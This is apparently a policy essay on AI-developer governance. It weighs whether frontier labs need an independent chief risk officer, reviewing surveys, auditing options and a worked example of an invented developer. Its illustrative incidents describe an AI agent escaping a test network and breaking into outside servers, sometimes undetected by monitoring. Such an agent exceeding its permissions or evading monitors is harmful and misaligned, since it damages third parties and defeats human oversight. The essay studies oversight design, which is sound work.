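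Of the 38 people who answered the optional question about a CRO, 30 (79%) agreed that these companies should have one, 19 of them strongly. One disagreed, three were neutral and four did not know. Support was similar for a board risk committee (81% of 37 people) and for an internal audit team (86% of all 51).

Average agreement across the survey's 50 proposals was 85%, slightly higher than agreement with the CRO proposal. The survey also described the CRO only as "a senior executive who is responsible for risk management", so respondents could agree whether they wanted the officer to work under the head of research or have a direct line to the board. Campos and colleagues might object to the wording, since it could make the officer a risk owner.

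Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, and they acknowledge they probably favoured experts they already knew. They suggest that future surveys include people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, who would have more experience working with safety officers. The answers are also opinions from spring 2023, several months before Anthropic published the first safety framework.

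### The people who understand the risk build the models

A researcher who has spent six months training a model knows how it behaves far better than someone newly hired from a bank. Schuett concedes that few people know both AI and auditing, and suggests hiring people from each field and teaching them the other.

The best reply is that an officer does not need to know more than the researchers, and only has to be able to check what they say. Suppose they report that a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, having given it one attempt at each. An attacker can try as often as he likes. If every attempt at every task has a 20% chance of success, the model will solve a given task at least once in ten attempts with probability

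1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 20%. An engineer with some computing time and access to the model could find this out without being a better researcher than the person who trained it.

The objection is therefore a good reason to provide the officer with engineers and computing time. It rules out the model only at a company that provides neither. Schuett thinks companies should arguably not give the second line's work to their existing technical safety teams, because these teams rarely see risk management as their job. That seems too strict for an AI developer, where those teams may contain most of the people who can check the tests. The officer could borrow some of them for a year at a time, provided that nobody checks their own recent work.

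### Nobody has agreed on a loss limit

An AI developer has no accepted numerical limit for risk, so its risk officer may have to argue from a general sense that a model is too dangerous. A bank's chief risk officer, by contrast, can point out that a trading desk has lost $12 million against a limit of $10 million. Aviation also has a numerical limit, and Campos and colleagues cite the American rule that a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

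Campos and colleagues propose a substitute. The developer first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then sets thresholds in pairs. If a model reaches a certain score on a dangerous task, the company's protections must have reached a certain standard. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, requires a specified level of computer security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer cannot meet the security standard, it must pause development.

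The weak point is inferring a 1% annual risk in the real world from a 60% score on a test. This inference depends on expert judgement, and Campos and colleagues accept that such links are hard to establish. The threshold would look just as precise if the real risk were 5%. Researchers might also avoid reaching a threshold by testing less thoroughly as a model approaches it.

A doubtful threshold is still useful if the company sets it before anyone has a model to defend. A head of research whose model crosses the threshold with a score of 63% must then ask openly for an exception, and the officer can object by citing a rule that the head of research accepted a year earlier. Banks' loss limits also depend on risk models that can be wrong. Without an agreed measure, the officer is easier to overrule, but the company also needs the officer to maintain the thresholds and notice when the evidence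 behind them changes.

### Bank risk officers have a supervisor behind them

A CRO at a large bank who angers the chief executive can cite a regulator's rules, but a risk officer at an AI developer has much less to rely on in the same situation.

The risk-officer model has some legal support. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European code of practice requires its signatories to decide who assesses whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets each company choose who does this work, so an officer could not cite it to keep a particular post or reporting line.

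GE Capital and Citicorp created their risk officers' posts themselves, and Paul Moore lost his job at HBOS even though the bank had a supervisor. These cases can be used to argue that a supervisor is neither necessary nor sufficient, but a company can abolish a voluntary post when the officer becomes inconvenient, which is when the post matters. Schuett wants developers to set up internal audit now, but he does not think the public should rely on them to do so voluntarily, and he expects that regulation will eventually be needed.

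This is the hardest of the five objections to answer. A developer can partly substitute for a supervisor by promising to announce any removal of the officer and to explain the reasons to outside evaluators, but this doesn't replace a supervisor's power to punish the company for breaking that promise.

### The danger comes before the release

An aircraft's risks appear once it starts flying, as Campos and colleagues note, whereas an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still training it. An officer who only approved releases would have had no say over the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released it.

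Experts paid less attention to this problem in 2023. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the proposal that companies should treat internal use of a model much like a public release ranked 45th of 50 in average support, and only 10 of the 36 people who answered strongly agreed. Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that outside checks still largely missed the risks of internal use.

This objection counts against one version of the officer's job. An officer who certifies a finished product, like the qualified person at a drug company, would act too late. A bank's chief risk officer is a better model because they monitor the bank's positions continuously, not just when it launches a product. The equivalent officer at an AI developer would monitor training runs and internal use.

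Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the risk management early, while the company is planning a training run. Researchers can use smaller models to predict which thresholds the large one will cross, and can build the protections in advance. The launch is also further away at that stage, so there is less pressure to cut the work short.

Speed is a more serious difference from banking. An agent that escapes at night can do a lot of harm before the officer wakes up, so the officer needs deputies on duty around the clock. Some runs may also need software that pauses them automatically.

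### Founders can replace the board

A chief executive who controls most of the votes could remove directors who listen to the risk officer. A developer's charter could protect those directors from removal, as the FTC's order did for Facebook's privacy committee, but a chief executive with enough votes to adopt such a rule may also have enough to repeal it. The charter must therefore also restrict repeal of the rule.

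Board access still has some value without such a rule. A founder can ignore an officer's memo without anyone outside the company noticing, but replacing three directors just after they met the officer would invite questions from employees, investors and the press.

Founders also have power beyond their votes. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them then had to resign after criticism from inside and outside the company. They had the formal power to dismiss him but still lost the dispute. Schuett cites reports that they felt Altman had withheld important information from them, but warns that many details were not public. A risk officer or auditor with a dated record of what managers had and had not told the board might have helped the directors make their case, though Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

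### Committees, research chiefs, auditors and evaluators

A developer that doubts the value of a CRO has other choices, and it can combine them.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | Members bring different kinds of expertise | No single member has to act, least of all at night |
| Research chief who also runs safety | Hears of problems early and can act at once | Settles every conflict between speed and safety alone |
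| Internal audit | Can examine any part of the company and answers to the board | Usually finds a fault after people have worked with it for some time |
| Evaluators from outside who work inside the company | Their employer is not the company | The company decides what they see, and perhaps whether to invite them back |

A safety committee and a risk officer work well together. The committee can weigh difficult questions, such as whether a test measures a model's ability to help make a weapon. The officer can prepare the committee's meetings, record who disagreed and take a matter to the directors even if the other members would rather not. Without an officer, the committee tends to depend on whichever manager sends it the papers.

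Giving the research chief the safety post makes most sense at a company with forty employees, where there may be nobody else to do it. A large company saves little by combining the posts, compared with the cost of training a model, and the conflict of interest is larger. A developer that wants its safety engineers to sit with the researchers, as OpenAI does, can still have them send their findings to an officer outside the research department.

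#### What auditors could check, and how often

Gomez and colleagues have worked out the internal audit option in most detail. They divide what auditors could examine into three layers:

- the model, including whether tests of its dangerous capabilities can be trusted;
- the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
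- governance, such as who may approve a release and whether warnings reach the board.

The researchers judge audits of the AI model to be the most direct, but also the most expensive, the most likely to delay a release and the quickest to go out of date. Governance audits cost less and stay valid for longer, but a company can do well in one even if its controls do not work. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet it left known security holes open and attackers used one. The ratings rest on the researchers' own judgement because hardly any developer has tried such audits.

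Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit would on average miss two of every three. Even a rapid review, on a narrow question and with limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks, or about half the time between releases. Auditors are therefore better suited to checking whether the monitoring works than to deciding whether a training run in progress should continue.

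The researchers favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists from outside. The head of audit knows the company and can keep the most sensitive material in-house, while the specialists supply skills and credibility. A young company could also begin with an outside firm. The British bank Monzo did this in 2018 and had moved most of its auditing in-house by 2024.

#### Evaluators inside the company

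Outside reviewers often know little about the company and see it only for a short time. Reviewers who work inside the company avoid both problems, but their conclusions still depend on what they are allowed to see. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence. Such a reviewer can tell whether an argument is coherent, but has to trust the company about many of the facts.

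Evaluators who stay for a year will see more, but they will also make friends with the staff and may begin to share their view of what is normal, as risk staff at banks sometimes do. Rotating the evaluators regularly would help, though each new group would have to be taught how the company works.

A board that hears from an officer, a committee, auditors and several groups of evaluators can receive too many reports that use the same words differently. Schuett recommends common terms and thresholds, and joint reports where appropriate. Joint reports save directors time, but they should still see any disagreement in full. If the officer thinks the monitoring is adequate and an evaluator has just evaded it, two conflicting reports would be better than an agreed paragraph about "areas for improvement".

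For a large developer, the best combination is probably an officer who can act within hours, auditors who check whether the officer's information is reliable, and evaluators whom the chief executive cannot quietly dismiss.

### A design for an invented developer

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with 900 employees. Its founder is the chief executive and holds 55% of the votes. Five of its nine directors are independent, and three of those five form the risk committee. All numbers in this example and the incident that follows are illustrative.

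| Provision | Larkfield's rule (all numbers illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Executive line | The officer reports to the chief executive on daily matters. The chief executive may comment on the officer's reports but may not change them |
| Board line | The risk committee appoints the officer, sets the officer's pay and budget, and meets the officer privately every quarter |
| Trigger: escape | An agent reaches a system that it has no permission to use. The engineer on watch tells the officer within 1 hour of the alarm, and the officer tells the chief executive and the committee's chair within 4 hours of hearing |
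| Trigger: capability | A model solves half of an agreed set of hacking tasks before the matching security is in place. The testers tell the officer within 24 hours, and the officer tells the committee within 3 days |
| Trigger: judgement | Somebody has reasonable grounds to fear serious harm that the other triggers do not cover. They tell the officer within 24 hours, or the chair if the concern is about the officer. The officer has another 24 hours to tell the chair |
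| Record and next step | Every report goes into a log that nobody can delete. A person who gets no answer within 24 hours goes to the chair |
| Stop authority | The officer, or the deputy on duty, can pause any training run or internal use, but cannot approve one |
| Appeal | The head of research can appeal to the committee, which rules within 48 hours. The work stays paused until it rules |
| Removal | Four of the five independent directors must agree, after hearing the officer. Larkfield then gives its outside evaluators the reasons. Changing this rule takes two-thirds of the votes |

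The head of research is responsible for the risks of training and decides which runs to start. The risk officer can only pause runs, so never has to defend a decision to approve one.

The founder could get around the removal rule. Changing the rule would require allies with about 12% of the votes, but the founder's 55% is enough to elect new directors at the next annual meeting, and four of them could then dismiss the officer. To prevent this, Larkfield would have to require two-thirds of the votes to replace an independent director as well. Few founders would agree to that unless investors or a regulator insisted.

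### The incident, hour by hour

Larkfield is training a model on hacking tasks. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, one of its agents finds an unguarded route out of the test network and starts breaking into other companies' servers, one every hour. Two other training runs use the same network, and each day a run is delayed costs Larkfield $2 million.

The table compares how the incident unfolds under Larkfield's rules with how it unfolds when the officer reports to the head of research. In the second case, the head of research must approve any pause and edits what the officer sends to higher levels of the firm.

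| Hours after the escape (illustrative) | Officer reports to the chief executive and the board | Officer reports to the head of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring software raises an alarm, and the engineer on watch begins to check it | The same |
| 2 | The engineer confirms the escape and calls the officer | The same |
| 3 | The officer pauses all three runs | The officer asks for a pause. The head of research has the engineers block one address instead |
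| 5 | The officer calls the chief executive and the committee's chair | The agent is using a different address. The head of research wants the run to reach its next save point, at hour 24 |
| 8 | Larkfield warns the owners of the three servers | The officer starts a report for Monday |
| 12 | The head of research appeals for the other two runs | The run continues |
| 26 | Engineers finish closing the route and testing the network | The owner of a server complains to Larkfield |
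| 27 | The committee reads the engineers' results | The head of research pauses the run |
| 30 | The committee lets the other two runs restart and keeps the first one paused | The head of research changes "break-in" to "unplanned network activity" in the report |

Under Larkfield's rules, the agent breaks into three servers, and the committee's chair knows within five hours. If the risk officer reports to the head of research instead, the agent breaks into 27, and the directors first read about it seven weeks later in their quarterly papers. Without lying, the head of research has made a series of choices that each seemed reasonable to someone with a run to finish.

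The independent officer costs money too. Pausing the other two runs for 27 hours costs $4.5 million, and neither turned out to have misbehaved. If an escape from one of them would have cost $50 million, the pause was worthwhile as long as the chance of an escape was above 9%. The engineer's check also matters because pauses are expensive. If the monitor raised 29 false alarms a year, pausing one run for six hours after each would cost $14.5 million, and the officer would soon become unpopular.

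The comparison is also hard on heads of research, many of whom would pause the run at once. If this one hesitates in only one incident out of four, the average number of servers is

0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 27 = 9,

compared with three for an independent officer who always acts at hour three. A timid officer would lose that advantage, whatever the reporting line.

### The same incident, undetected for six weeks

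Suppose Larkfield has its independent officer, but the monitoring software does not cover the route the agent found. Nobody notices until the owner of a server writes to the company on the 42nd day. The officer then pauses everything within two hours and calls the chair, as the rules require.

By then the agent has had 1,008 hours. At one server an hour, it would have broken into 1,008 servers, although it would probably have run out of easy targets first. If the officer had reported to the head of research, the pause might have come 24 hours later, giving the agent about 2% more time. The reporting line therefore has almost no effect on the damage in this case, although it accounted for most of the damage when the monitor worked.

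The officer can also achieve less after six weeks. The training run finished in the third week, and 300 employees now use the model in their daily work, so the officer also has to stop them from using it. Larkfield keeps its network records for only 30 days, so the records from the first 12 days are gone, and nobody can tell the directors what the agent did in that time.

Testing the monitoring would have helped more than any change to the officer's position. Larkfield could let its outside evaluators try every two weeks to get a harmless agent out of the network without setting off an alarm. If each attempt has a 50% chance of exposing the gap, the first could find it after two weeks instead of six. The chance that three attempts all miss it is 12.5% if they are independent, but they probably would not be, since evaluators who overlook a route once may well overlook it again.

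The officer should not lead the inquiry into the agent's escape, because an officer who has told the committee every quarter that the monitoring was adequate has a reason to say nobody could have foreseen it. Larkfield's internal auditors report to the board separately, so they are better placed to ask why the software missed the escape. Even if they begin a rapid review on the day the letter arrives, and it takes the six to eight weeks that Gomez and colleagues give, the directors will not have an answer until 12 to 14 weeks after the agent got out.
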